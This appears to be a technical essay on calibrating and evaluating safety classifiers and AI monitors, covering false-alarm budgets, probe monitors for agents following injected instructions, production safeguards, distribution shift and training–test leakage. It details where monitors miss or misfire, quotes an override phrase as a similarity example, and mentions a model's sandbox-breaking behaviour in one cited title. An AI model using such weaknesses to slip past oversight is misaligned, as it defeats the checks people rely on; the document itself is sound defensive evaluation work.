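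If a task has ten independent checks, a 5% false-alarm budget per task allows a rate of only 0.51% per check. A safer method is to give each task the highest score among its checks and calibrate on those scores, because this doesn't assume the checks are independent. Each safe task then supplies one calibration negative, so there are usually far fewer negatives than checks.

### Four monitors with locked thresholds

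Gao followed this procedure in four settings, using the 95% rule and budgets of 5% and 10%. In Models Under Pressure, the monitor predicts whether a user's message describes a high-stakes situation. In LASR, it predicts whether the language model Llama 3.2 3B is about to refuse a request. In AgentDojo, an agent has just read a tool result with hidden instructions, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will follow them. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether a web agent will fail its task.

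Each setting compared a text-based model, a probe and a joint monitor that combines the two. The joint monitors' results were:

| Setting | Calibration negatives | ROC AUC | False alarms at 5% budget | Detected at 5% budget | False alarms at 10% budget | Detected at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
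| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The first two monitors rank cases very well but miss more than a quarter of positives at the 5% budget. Neither meets Gao's requirement of 80% detection at both budgets, although the 80% figure was a project rule with no wider significance.

Part of the shortfall in Models Under Pressure comes from the small calibration set. With 69 negatives, the 95% rule allows none of them above the threshold, and the monitor used only 0.7 of the 5 percentage points in its false-alarm budget. More calibration data might have allowed a lower threshold and higher detection. This explains much less of the shortfall on LASR, where detection at the 5% budget rose only from 71.9% to 74.8% when Gao dropped the probe's safety margin. The main problem there is that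 many positives score no higher than the top few percent of negatives.

Adding a probe to the text-based model still raised detection at the 5% false-alarm budget by 26 percentage points in Models Under Pressure and by 11 in LASR. About a fifth of LASR's test requests had also appeared in its training data, but leaving them out hardly changed the results.

The results on AgentDojo were much worse. A secondary probe, which averages activations over the whole request, had a ROC AUC of 0.922, but it detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget and only 4 at the 10% budget. This comparison makes the probe look a little worse than it is, because the ROC AUC was calculated over single attempts, whereas a case covers up to ten attempts at the same task. The main probe's ROC AUC, calculated by case, was only 0.80.

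At the 10% budget, the main probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%) and the joint monitor in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. Gao therefore concludes that the two sets differed, even though the agent, the code and the thresholds had stayed the same. False alarm rates also varied by task. At the 5% budget, the text-based monitor's rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks set in the chat program Slack.

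Gao then recalculated the AgentDojo results with different units of alarm. At the 5% budget, the text-based monitor detected 2 of 38 positives when each case was ten attempts, but 5 of 14 when each case was a single attempt. Only four of the ten possible single-attempt versions had enough negatives to set a threshold, and detection among those four ranged from 5% to 36%. An operator whose agents don't retry tasks would therefore learn little from the ten-attempt result.

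On ST-WebAgentBench, the probe alone had a ROC AUC of 0.874, but the alarm rule abstained for lack of negatives. A rule that never fires has a false positive rate of zero, and Gao rightly does not count that as a success.

A further experiment on LASR trained a monitor to maximise partial AUC up to a 10% false positive rate. Its full ROC AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. However, Gao had already seen the test results by then, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. The method is therefore worth trying, but this evidence is not yet enough to rely on it.

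Gao acknowledges several limits to the study. The first two analyses were retrospective, and the other two each used one layer of one small model. AgentDojo covered only one kind of attack and had 38 positive cases, short of the 40 Gao had required in advance. The study didn't measure the cost of reviewing or blocking, or test attackers who adapt to the monitor. Because the settings aren't a random sample, the results also can't show how often such monitors fail in general.

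### When calibration data and deployment data differ

A threshold that keeps false alarms within budget on the calibration data can produce far too many on other data. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on short prompts and then tested them on ordinary coding requests padded with other code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. One probe design flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of the long ones, and another went from 1.9% to 44%. Both designs score a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens, so the rates probably rose because a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances to produce a high score, the same compounding that affects repeated checks. The design they selected for further work takes averages over short stretches of text and then uses the highest, and its rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%.

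Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested two ways to deal with such changes. The first is an alarm that compares the distribution of recent scores with a reference distribution and fires when the largest gap between their cumulative curves is too big. It detected 87% of simulated changes, with an average delay of about 40 prompts. Most of these changes replaced benign prompts with harmful ones, which is easier to detect than a change in how people phrase ordinary requests. The alarm also has its own threshold, and without recalibration its false alarm rate rose 5.4-fold on mixed production traffic.

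The second remedy is a weighted form of conformal prediction, a family of methods related to conformal risk control. It gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new data. To set the weights, a small model learns to distinguish calibration cases from new ones using the classifier's internal representations. For three of four safety classifiers, this model separated the two groups perfectly, which pushed every weight to its minimum, so the correction had no effect, and no error message appeared. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions helped on the one type of change where Leong measured it. The method's set of possible labels included the true label in more cases, an increase of 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma.

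Recalibrating on recent traffic is simpler, and when positives are rare it needs almost no labels. If the operator sets the threshold so that the classifier flags 0.1% of all recent conversations, the false positive rate on those conversations can't be noticeably above 0.1%. It will usually be lower, because some of the flagged conversations are real positives. The operator still needs labelled positives to measure how many of them the new threshold catches.

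### What counts as a flag

Many systems have more than two outcomes, and the evaluator has to decide which ones count as flags. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own detector, CASCADE. It screens text that reaches a language model through outside tools, and either allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person. They ran three versions of it on 3,479 malicious and 1,521 benign texts.

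| Version | Referred to a person | False positive rate, referrals count as flags | Recall, referrals count as flags | False positive rate, only blocks count | Recall, only blocks count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0 | 6.05% | 61.05% | 6.05% | 61.05% |
| Full pipeline | 3,424 | 11.70% | 94.77% | 1.51% | 0.80% |
| Full pipeline with language-model review | 1,932 | 11.70% | 94.77% | 4.73% | 42.28% |

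No single definition of a flag gives the second row both 94.77% recall and a 1.51% false positive rate, though a careless or dishonest summary could combine them. The pipeline refers 68.5% of all texts to a person and blocks only 51, so in practice it sorts a reviewer's queue. If referrals count as flags, the second and third versions look identical, even though the language model takes 1,492 texts off that queue by blocking them, 1,443 of them malicious and 49 benign.

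The decision records also showed that the documented threshold had little effect on which texts were blocked. The threshold rule blocked 24 texts, all among the first 48, because the software used different thresholds while it warmed up. Every later block in the full pipeline came from a filter meant for outgoing responses, which the software had applied to incoming text. That filter caused all 23 false blocks, mostly by reacting to words such as "password". The released code contained four different values for the review threshold, and the researchers had to infer from patterns in the scores which one the software used.

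CASCADE's developers were unusually candid in auditing their own system. But they had fitted its thresholds on the texts used in the audit, so none of these rates estimates how well it would do on new ones.

### Thresholds in production

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data, instead of setting a false-alarm budget. False positives on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, so one percentage point of false positives counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. At the chat service's prevalence, one point is 9,990 harmless conversations and ten points are 100 positives, so these weights would make one missed attack about as bad as 100 false alarms. False positives on hard negatives had a weight of 2 and counted only in the test score, because the validation data contained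 no hard negatives.

The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of short hard negatives, and it missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, with ordinary prompts as the negatives, its precision would be about 12%. Kramár and colleagues also used two thresholds, so that the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies those in between. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. The probes that Google has deployed may use different thresholds from those in this research.

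Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic used a false-alarm budget of 0.1%, setting the thresholds of two earlier systems so that each refused that share of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. On production traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries, both below the budget. In their final system, a probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. In a December 2025 shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service, this system flagged 0.05% of production queries.

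They compare this 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the older figure is an increase in refusals per conversation and the newer one is a flag rate per query. The 0.073% for their own version of the older design is a fairer comparison, and the improvement over it is much smaller. Because the 0.05% is a share of all queries, including harmful ones, the false positive rate can be at most about 0.05%, but the figure doesn't show what share of the flags were correct. In the running example, a 0.05% flag rate would mean 500 flags, so the system could catch at most half of the 1,000 positives.

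Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness by how often hired testers found a serious weakness. The testers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. With only one weakness found, a 95% interval for the new rate extends to 0.028 per thousand attempts, above the older design's 0.019, so these data aren't enough to establish that the new system is more robust.

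Anthropic has deliberately accepted many more false alarms for its Fable models. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign but that the classifier blocks anyway. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, which makes a false alarm less harmful than an outright refusal and helps to justify a larger budget. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the company chose a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model had become more capable. It reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but says that the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of another model, Opus 5. According to *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic put the trigger rate for Fable 5 at under 5% of sessions.

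The published figures use different units and measure different things:

| System | One case is | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini research probe | A prompt | False positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | A conversation | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | A query | 0.05% flagged |
| Fable 5 safeguards | A session | Under 5% triggered |

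If flags fell independently, a rate of 0.05% per query could affect up to 4.9% of people who each send 100 queries, so the last two rows are closer than they look. The Fable safeguards also cover far more subjects.

More recent announcements give only relative changes. Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier's training data and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before. Raising a threshold would also reduce blocks, but it would let more harmful requests through, so judging a fall in blocks requires measuring recall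 on the same version.

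## How information leaks from training data into test data

The measurements so far assume that the test cases are new to the classifier. If information about them reached the classifier during training, recall will look too high and the false positive rate too low, and a narrow confidence interval will make these wrong estimates look reliable. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) counts 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their running count had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024, according to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026).

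Kapoor and Narayanan divide leakage into three types: poor separation of training and test data, features the classifier shouldn't have, and a test set unlike the cases the researchers make claims about. The third type includes problems that most definitions of leakage exclude, such as leaving borderline cases out of a study of autism, which made the test easier without passing any information from test data to training data.

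### Duplicates and near-copies

The simplest leak is a test case with a copy in the training data. Suppose that a share d of the test positives have such copies and the classifier flags all of these, but flags only a share r of the positives that are new to it. Then

measured recall = d + (1 − d) × r

If a classifier detects 60% of new positives but every positive that has a copy in the training data, and half of the test positives have such copies, its measured recall is 80%. Copies of negatives lower the measured false positive rate in the same way. Shuffling doesn't prevent this, because in five-fold cross-validation it puts the two members of a pair in different folds about 80% of the time.

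Copies can also arise inside a language model, where reading the prompts would not reveal them. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) further trained (fine-tuned) language models on either correct or incorrect answers, then trained probes to tell the two versions apart by their activations. As a control, Zolfaghari also fine-tuned two versions on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe should have struggled to separate these, but its ROC AUC was close to 1.0. Short or formulaic answers had produced identical activation vectors, and stratified cross-validation had split copies between the training and test folds. Zolfaghari confirmed this by comparing the vectors bit by bit, then kept each set of copies within one fold.

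Correcting for the duplicates was right, but they can't have been the main cause of the high score, because the control's AUC was still 0.99 to 1.00 in all five models afterwards. The paper doesn't give the AUC before the correction for comparison. Fine-tuning apparently leaves a trace in the activations whatever data it uses.

### Cases with a shared origin

Two cases can differ in every sentence and still share a user, a jailbreak template or a parent document. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a classifier can learn to recognise their shared origin. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted gene mutations from images of tissue. The researchers made a claim about new patients, but they tested on patients whose images were also in the training data. Proteins from the same family cause the same problem when they are split between training and test data.

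Rare labels are especially prone to leakage because their positives often come from few sources. Suppose a test set has 100 positive prompts, ten from each of ten templates, and thousands of negatives from different users. With five random folds, the training data contains on average about seven other prompts from the same template as a given positive, and the chance that it contains none is about one in two million. Cross-validation therefore measures recall almost entirely on known templates. If the classifier flags 90% of prompts from known templates but 50% from new ones, the evaluator will report 90%. The false positive rate will be roughly right, since the negatives don't share templates in this way. At the chat service's prevalence of 0.1% and a false positive rate of 1%, the evaluator would expect a precision of 8.3%, but it would be 4.8% if all the positives came from new templates.

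Keeping related cases in the same fold prevents leakage only through the relationships that the evaluator has thought of. When Zolfaghari kept all answers to the same question in one fold, the honesty probes' AUC fell by at most 0.019. On reworded questions, their AUC was only 0.52 to 0.59. The reworded test may have used models with different training settings, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to matter.

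### Oversampling before the split

Researchers with few positives often create more of them, a step called oversampling. The simplest method repeats existing positives. The popular method SMOTE creates synthetic ones by picking a positive x and one of its nearest positive neighbours x′, then placing a new case at a random point between them:

new case = x + u × (x′ − x), with u drawn at random between 0 and 1

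Copying positive cases or blending them into synthetic ones is legitimate on training data alone. If researchers do this before splitting the data, copies or blends of the same positive case end up in both the training and test sets. The synthetic training cases then contain information about real test cases, and some synthetic cases become test cases themselves.

Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, looked for this error in 24 machine-learning studies of preterm birth. All 24 used the same public set of 300 recordings of electrical activity in the uterus, one per pregnancy, and 38 of the pregnancies ended in preterm birth. Eleven studies appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data. Two others had cut recordings into segments, which risks putting parts of one recording in both the training and test data.

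The leak can be severe when preterm recordings are simply repeated to balance the classes. Matching the 262 full-term recordings takes about seven copies of each preterm one. In ten-fold cross-validation, the chance that all seven copies of a recording land in the same fold is about one in a million, so the classifier has nearly always trained on an exact copy of the preterm recording it is tested on.

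Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt the methods of all 11 studies. Seven of the studies had reported ROC AUCs, which ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The table gives the scores from the rebuilt methods for those seven, along with the results of a test on 10,000 random points, 10% of them randomly labeled positive.

| Oversampling | ROC AUC, seven preterm-birth methods | ROC AUC, random data |
|---|---|---|
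| Before the split | 0.92 to 0.99 | 0.95 |
| After the split | 0.47 to 0.62 | 0.48 |
| None | 0.44 to 0.58 | 0.49 |

The random data contain nothing to learn, so the entire rise from 0.48 to 0.95 is leakage. In the preterm-birth data, correct oversampling raised AUC by about 0.02 to 0.11 across the 11 methods. With only 38 positives, though, a 95% interval around an AUC of 0.55 extends roughly 0.1 either way, so most of the corrected scores are consistent with guessing.

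The original papers didn't describe every step, so Vandewiele and colleagues filled the gaps with whatever choices gave the best results. Even then, they could come near the published scores only by oversampling before splitting the data into training and test sets. This is strong but indirect evidence that the original studies made this error.

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes a check that requires no rebuilding and tests whether the published scores are arithmetically possible for the stated data and folds. For instance, if each of the 38 preterm recordings is tested once, recall must be a multiple of 1/38. If a paper reports any other value, the classifier must have been tested on a different number of positives, perhaps because some were synthetic.

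### Preprocessing and feature selection on all the data

Before training, researchers often rescale features, fill in missing values or discard features that seem useless. If they base these steps on the whole dataset, the test cases influence the training data. The damage depends on how much the step can reveal about the labels. Rescaling a feature by its overall average reveals almost nothing, because the average doesn't depend on the labels and barely changes when the test cases are left out.

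Selecting features by how well they predict the label is more dangerous, particularly with few positives. Suppose a dataset has ten positives and 10,000 meaningless yes-or-no features, each true half the time. By chance, about ten features will be true for all ten positives. If a researcher selects those features before cross-validating, they will hold for every positive in every test fold. If the researcher instead selects features using only the eight positives in the training folds, about 39 will look perfect, but on average they will hold for only half of the test positives, which shows that they don't predict the label. With 100 positives, a meaningless feature would almost never be true for all of them.

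Most of the leaks that Kapoor and Narayanan found in civil war research came from mistakes in imputation, the step of filling in missing values. Political scientists had long studied civil wars with logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In the 2010s, some turned to more complex models, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. Several papers in leading journals reported that the complex models predicted the outbreak of war much better than logistic regression, sometimes almost perfectly.

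Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on predicting civil war that tested on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four contained leaks, the same four that claimed an advantage for complex models. A 2016 paper by Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Papers from 2017 and 2019 reused an imputed dataset incorrectly, and another from 2019 used features that were proxies for the outcome.

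Imputation leaks the outcome if the program uses the outcome to fill in missing values. Suppose a country's growth rate is missing for most years, and the program fills each gap with the average from similar years. If it treats two years as similar partly because war broke out in both, the filled-in growth rate will correlate with war in the test data too. Kapoor and Narayanan report that complex models fitted these false patterns more easily than logistic regression, which the leaks also affected.

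With the errors corrected, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Even this comparison favored the complex models, because the logistic regression models had been designed to explain past wars, not predict new ones. Nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers alone, and the many papers published without code remain unchecked.

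Because war is rare, the results were uncertain even without leakage. In one of the 12 papers, the test data contained only 11 outbreaks. That paper's model had an AUC of 0.85 with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and Kapoor and Narayanan found that it was not significantly better than the paper's simpler models. Nine of the 12 papers reported no significance tests or measures of uncertainty when they compared models.

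### Future information

When data collected over time is split at random, the classifier trains partly on cases that are newer than the test cases. Suppose a new jailbreak spreads in June. A classifier trained on a random 80% of the year's prompts will have trained on many examples of it before being tested on the rest. In use, it would have had to classify the first examples without having trained on any. The random split raises the score because the training data includes examples of attacks, slang and products that wouldn't have been available when the classifier had to make its decision.

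Roth measured this effect on 14 datasets with real dates by comparing random splits with splits that always trained on the past and tested on the future, using training sets of the same size. Random splits raised ROC AUC by 0.023 on average, but it rose in only 57% of the datasets. For card fraud, the increase was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 payments and 0.013 in the full dataset. There was no increase among 92 sets of currency prices, where the past should help little in predicting the future.

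### Features that contain the label

Some features reveal the label directly. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. No split can fix this, because the feature reveals the label in both the training and test data. When a dataset combines several sources, a case's source can also reveal its label if all the cases from that source belong to one class.

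Hasan (2026), in *CRC-Screen*, deals carefully with one leak but leaves this kind open. Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences, usually by looking for similarity to known hazards. Hasan wanted to detect toxins from families of organisms missing from the list of known hazards. The data were 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from the UniProt database. CRC-Screen combines three scores:

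- The sequence score is the protein's highest similarity to any known toxin, based on shared runs of five amino acids.
- The panel score comes from five language models that read the protein's UniProt annotation and estimate how hazardous it is.
- The text score measures how close the annotation is to those of known toxins, after another language model has turned each annotation into a vector.

A logistic regression combines the scores, and conformal risk control sets the threshold for a target miss rate of 5%. With 51 to 58 toxins for calibration, this target allows one miss among them. Hasan repeated the procedure ten times, each time holding out all toxins from one family of organisms, such as a group of snakes or spiders.

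The sequence and text scores both depend on a reference set of known toxins, so information can leak through it even when the training and test cases are separate. If the reference set included the held-out family, a pit viper toxin would match its own relatives and get a high score. Hasan therefore recalculated both scores in every fold, using only the training toxins as references. Any classifier that compares prompts to a library of known attacks needs the same precaution.

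CRC-Screen missed none of the 138 held-out toxins. It wrongly flagged one harmless protein, which gave a false positive rate of 5% in one fold and 0% in the other nine. The sequence score alone flagged every harmless protein in all ten folds, because unfamiliar toxins scored so low that meeting the target required a threshold below every protein's score. Hasan's similarity measure is cruder than the alignment tools companies use, so the companies' systems may do better.

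The 0% miss rate is probably weak evidence that unfamiliar toxins would be caught. A protein counts as a toxin in this study if its UniProt entry has the keyword "Toxin". Both the published prompt for the language models and the text that Hasan turned into vectors include the protein's list of keywords, and the paper doesn't describe removing "Toxin" from it. The prompt also instructs the models to give a score of at least 0.5 to most proteins "explicitly annotated as a toxin". If the keyword was still there, a rule that only searched for that word would have caught every toxin with no false positives, whichever family Hasan held out.

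Deleting the keyword would be necessary but not sufficient, because names and descriptions in the annotation can also identify a protein as a toxin. The more basic problem is that a real screener wouldn't have this annotation. Hasan describes orders as arriving with a sequence and customer details, and someone secretly ordering a toxin has no reason to attach a database entry that identifies it. Hasan does acknowledge a related leak, in which the prompt names toxins such as ricin as examples even when their family is held out. The result for the sequence score stands because that score doesn't use the annotation.

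### Repeated use of the test set

Choosing the best of several classifiers by test score is also a leak, for the same reason as choosing a threshold on the test data. Part of the top classifier's lead is luck, which won't carry over to new cases.

Chance affects measured recall more when the test set has few positives. Suppose ten classifiers all have a true recall of 90% and make independent errors. With 20 test positives, there is a 73% chance that at least one of the ten finds all 20, and the best measured recall averages 98.6%. With 2,000 test positives, the best averages about 91%. Real classifiers tend to miss the same cases, so the best measured recall exceeds the true recall by less.

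### Which leaks matter most

Roth compared many of these leaks on 2,047 public datasets with two classes. The median dataset had 1,901 rows and 18 features. For each leak, Roth ran a correct and a leaky version of five-fold cross-validation on the same folds and recorded the difference in ROC AUC.

| Leak | Average rise in ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling or removing outliers using all the data | 0.000 |
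| Selecting features using all the data, fewer features than rows | 0.001 |
| The same, with more than one feature per ten rows | 0.018 |
| Stopping training when the test score is best | 0.008 |
| Replacing each category with its average label, using all the data | 0.021 |
| Adding copies of 10% of the test rows to the training data | About 0.013 to 0.026 for flexible models |
| Keeping the best of ten model configurations by test score | 0.040 |

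Rescaling, the leak textbooks warn about, is therefore the least harmful in the table. Choosing by test score raised AUC in 92% of datasets. Copies did the most damage to models that can memorise single cases, such as unrestricted decision trees, and much less to logistic regression.

The figure of 0.040 somewhat overstates the leak. The correct version picked a configuration at random, so part of the difference comes from choosing a better model, which is the purpose of model selection. Roth attributes about 90% of the gain at the median size to luck, based on how much scores vary when only the random starting point changes. That estimate is weakly supported, because Roth gives two different figures for reporting the best of ten starting points, 0.045 and 0.016. In a further experiment, the gain fell from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000. If the gain were luck that shrinks with the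 square root of the sample size, it would have fallen only to about 0.037. The larger samples also came from a different selection of datasets.

That experiment shrank the datasets to various sizes, and the leaks responded differently:

| Rows | Rescaling | Choosing by test score | Oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.115 | 0.247 |
| 500 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.109 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.069 |
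| 10,000 | 0.000 | 0.039 | Not reported |

Roth describes oversampling the data before splitting it into training and test sets, but says elsewhere that no copies ended up on both sides of the split. Increases in scores this large fit the first description better. SMOTE, which creates new positives by interpolating between existing ones, leaked as much as plain duplication, so interpolation gives no protection against leakage.

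This ranking applies to tidy tables of independent rows, and Roth warns against extending it to text or grouped data. Most public datasets no longer include the columns that identify users or patients, so Roth could test the effect of shared origins on only one dataset, of ad clicks, where a random split raised AUC by 0.01. That single result does not justify treating shared origins as a minor leak in prompts and agent sessions, where a handful of templates may supply most of the positives.

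## Splitting data by cluster or similarity threshold

If an evaluator knows that 50 prompts come from one jailbreak template, keeping all 50 in the same fold stops the template from leaking between training and test data. Often, though, nobody has recorded the template, author or protein family that cases share. The evaluator then has to infer which cases are related, usually by measuring their similarity, and keep similar ones on the same side of the split.

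The general procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a similarity measure and a similarity threshold, the value above which two cases may not lie on opposite sides of the split.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of cases.
3. Link each pair above the threshold.
4. Form clusters from the linked cases.
5. Assign each cluster as a whole to one fold.
6. Find the most similar training case for each test case, and check that none of these similarities exceeds the threshold.

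Step 6 is needed because several popular programs produce splits that fail it. One reason is that step 2 has so many pairs to compare, about 50 million for 10,000 prompts and 500 billion for a million. Fast programs skip most of the pairs and miss some that matter. Step 5 also has to give every fold enough positives, which is difficult when the positives are in only a few clusters.

### Three similarity measures

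For proteins, the standard measure is sequence identity, the percentage of positions at which two aligned sequences have the same amino acid. This percentage depends on which length is used as the denominator. Suppose two proteins are 100 and 200 amino acids long, and their best-matching stretch has 40 matches in 50 positions. Identity is 80% when divided by the length of the stretch, 40% by that of the shorter protein and 20% by that of the longer one. Two papers that both report a limit of 30% identity may therefore have applied different limits. Teufel, Gíslason and colleagues (2023), in *GraphPart*, point out that 80% identity is strong evidence of a relationship when it means 40 matches in 50 positions, but not 4 in 5. They use global alignment, which compares the two sequences from end to end.

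Related proteins can also have very low sequence identity. *Constructing benchmark test sets for biological sequence analysis using independent set algorithms* (Petti and Eddy, 2022) describes tests built so that every test protein belongs to the same family as the training proteins but is at most 25% identical to any of them. A 30% identity limit therefore doesn't keep whole families together, and a toxin classifier's test data could still include distant relatives of its training toxins.

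A common measure for text is the Jaccard similarity of character fragments, which is the number of different fragments two texts share divided by the number of different fragments in both combined. With five-character fragments, "Ignore all previous instructions" has 28 and "Ignore all prior instructions" has 25. They share 18 out of 35 different fragments, so their similarity is 0.51. The same one-word change in a 500-character prompt would give a similarity of about 0.97. A threshold of 0.8 therefore usually catches lightly edited copies of long templates but often misses edited copies of short prompts.

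MinHash is a fast way to estimate Jaccard similarity. A hash function turns each fragment into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. Every fragment in the two texts is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two minimums match only if the fragment with that number is in both texts. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. With 128 hash functions, the share of matches estimates a similarity of 0.8 to within about 0.07.

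Comparing these short signatures for every pair would still take too long, so programs usually add locality-sensitive hashing (LSH). They cut each signature into b bands of r numbers and compare only texts that agree on at least one whole band. For two texts with Jaccard similarity J, the chance of a comparison is

1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

With 16 bands of 8 numbers, the program compares about 95% of pairs whose similarity is 0.8 and 6% of pairs whose similarity is 0.5. It avoids nearly all the useless comparisons but misses about one in twenty pairs at the 0.8 threshold.

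Fragments can't identify a paraphrase in different words. For that, evaluators use embeddings, vectors that a language model computes for whole texts and that tend to be close together when the meanings are close. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cosine similarity = (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

Some models also give a text and its translation similar vectors. But embeddings can easily fail to match a prompt with an encoded version of it, such as one with letters replaced by numbers. They can also link prompts that should stay separate, such as a request to write ransomware and a request to remove it, because both are about the same subject. Similarity scores are scaled differently across models, so a threshold of 0.8 from one paper may be far too strict or too loose for another model.

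### Three prompts and two ways to cluster them

Suppose the similarity threshold is 0.8, and prompts A, B and C have these similarities: A–B 0.85, B–C 0.82 and A–C 0.60.

If cases A and B are similar enough to be linked, and so are B and C, then all three belong to one cluster, even if A and C have no direct link. Such a cluster is a connected component, a set of cases joined by direct or indirect links. *Connected components of a graph*, a page in the USEARCH documentation, notes that finding these components is the same as single-linkage clustering. No links run between components, so assigning whole components to folds keeps every pair above the threshold in the same fold without deleting any cases.

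Greedy clustering saves time by comparing each new case with only one representative of each cluster. If A is the first representative, B joins its cluster, but C is too different from A and starts a new one. The evaluator may then train on A and B and test on C, even though B and C have a similarity of 0.82. If B had come first, all three would have been in the same cluster, so the clusters depend on the order of the cases.

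| Method | Training side | Test side | Highest similarity across the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected components | A, B, C | None of the three | None |
| Greedy clustering from A | A, B | C | 0.82 |
| Greedy clustering from A, keeping only representatives | A | C | 0.60 |

The last row deletes B. Biologists have traditionally used greedy clustering this way, to thin a dataset until no two remaining sequences are too similar. This use is sound, but it discards the variation within each cluster, and when positives are rare, the discarded cases may include many of them.

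### Chains that merge the data

Connected components have the opposite fault. A chain of prompts, each 0.82 similar to the next, forms a single cluster even if the first and last prompts have nothing in common. Petti and Eddy describe protein families in which two otherwise distinct groups are linked by one "bridge" sequence that resembles members of both. Larger families are more likely to contain a bridge.

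A few links per case can join most of a dataset into one component. If links fell at random among 10,000 cases and each case had two on average, about 80% of the cases would end up in one component. Real data usually merge more slowly because the neighbours of a case tend to resemble each other. But Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) warn in *Refnd* that one component can take in most or all of a dataset, which makes a balanced split impossible.

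Raising the threshold would break the chains but let closer relatives cross the split. Other options are to delete some cases, such as the bridges, or to accept some similarity across the split and minimize it. The programs below differ mainly in which of these they do.

### CD-HIT and MMseqs2

CD-HIT and MMseqs2 are widely used programs for clustering proteins. *CD-HIT* (Fu, Niu and colleagues, 2012) describes a greedy method that takes the longest sequence as the first representative and works down to the shortest. Before aligning two sequences, the program counts the short fragments they share and skips the alignment if they share too few. MMseqs2 has a similar filter, but by default it chooses the sequence with the most remaining neighbours as its next representative.

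Both programs guarantee only that each sequence is similar enough to its cluster's representative. Teufel and colleagues therefore advise against splitting data by assigning these clusters to folds. When they tested this approach with five folds on protein and RNA datasets, pairs above the similarity threshold were still split between folds. Keeping only the representatives left fewer such pairs, but still a considerable number. Both programs did markedly worse on proteins shortened to 70 or 100 amino acids than on full-length ones.

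The pairs that remain after thinning are largely ones that the filters missed. In *Clustering huge protein sequence sets in linear time*, Steinegger and Söding (2018) clustered 123 million sequences at 50% identity, then searched 1,000 representatives for matches that the clustering should have caught. MMseqs2 combined with their very fast method Linclust missed 2%, the rival program UCLUST missed 10%, and Linclust alone missed 28%. *Accurately clustering biological sequences in linear time by relatedness sorting* (2024) also suggests that faster programs miss matches. On 16 million sequences, MMseqs2 produced 20% more clusters than the slower program Clusterize, and Linclust produced 33% more.

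Such misses hardly matter when these programs are used to compress databases, as they were built to do. Steinegger and Söding explain that a missed pair only adds an unnecessary cluster, whereas a wrong match can delete a unique sequence. In evaluation, a missed pair is the more serious error because it can leak information between folds, while a wrong match merely keeps two unrelated cases in the same fold.

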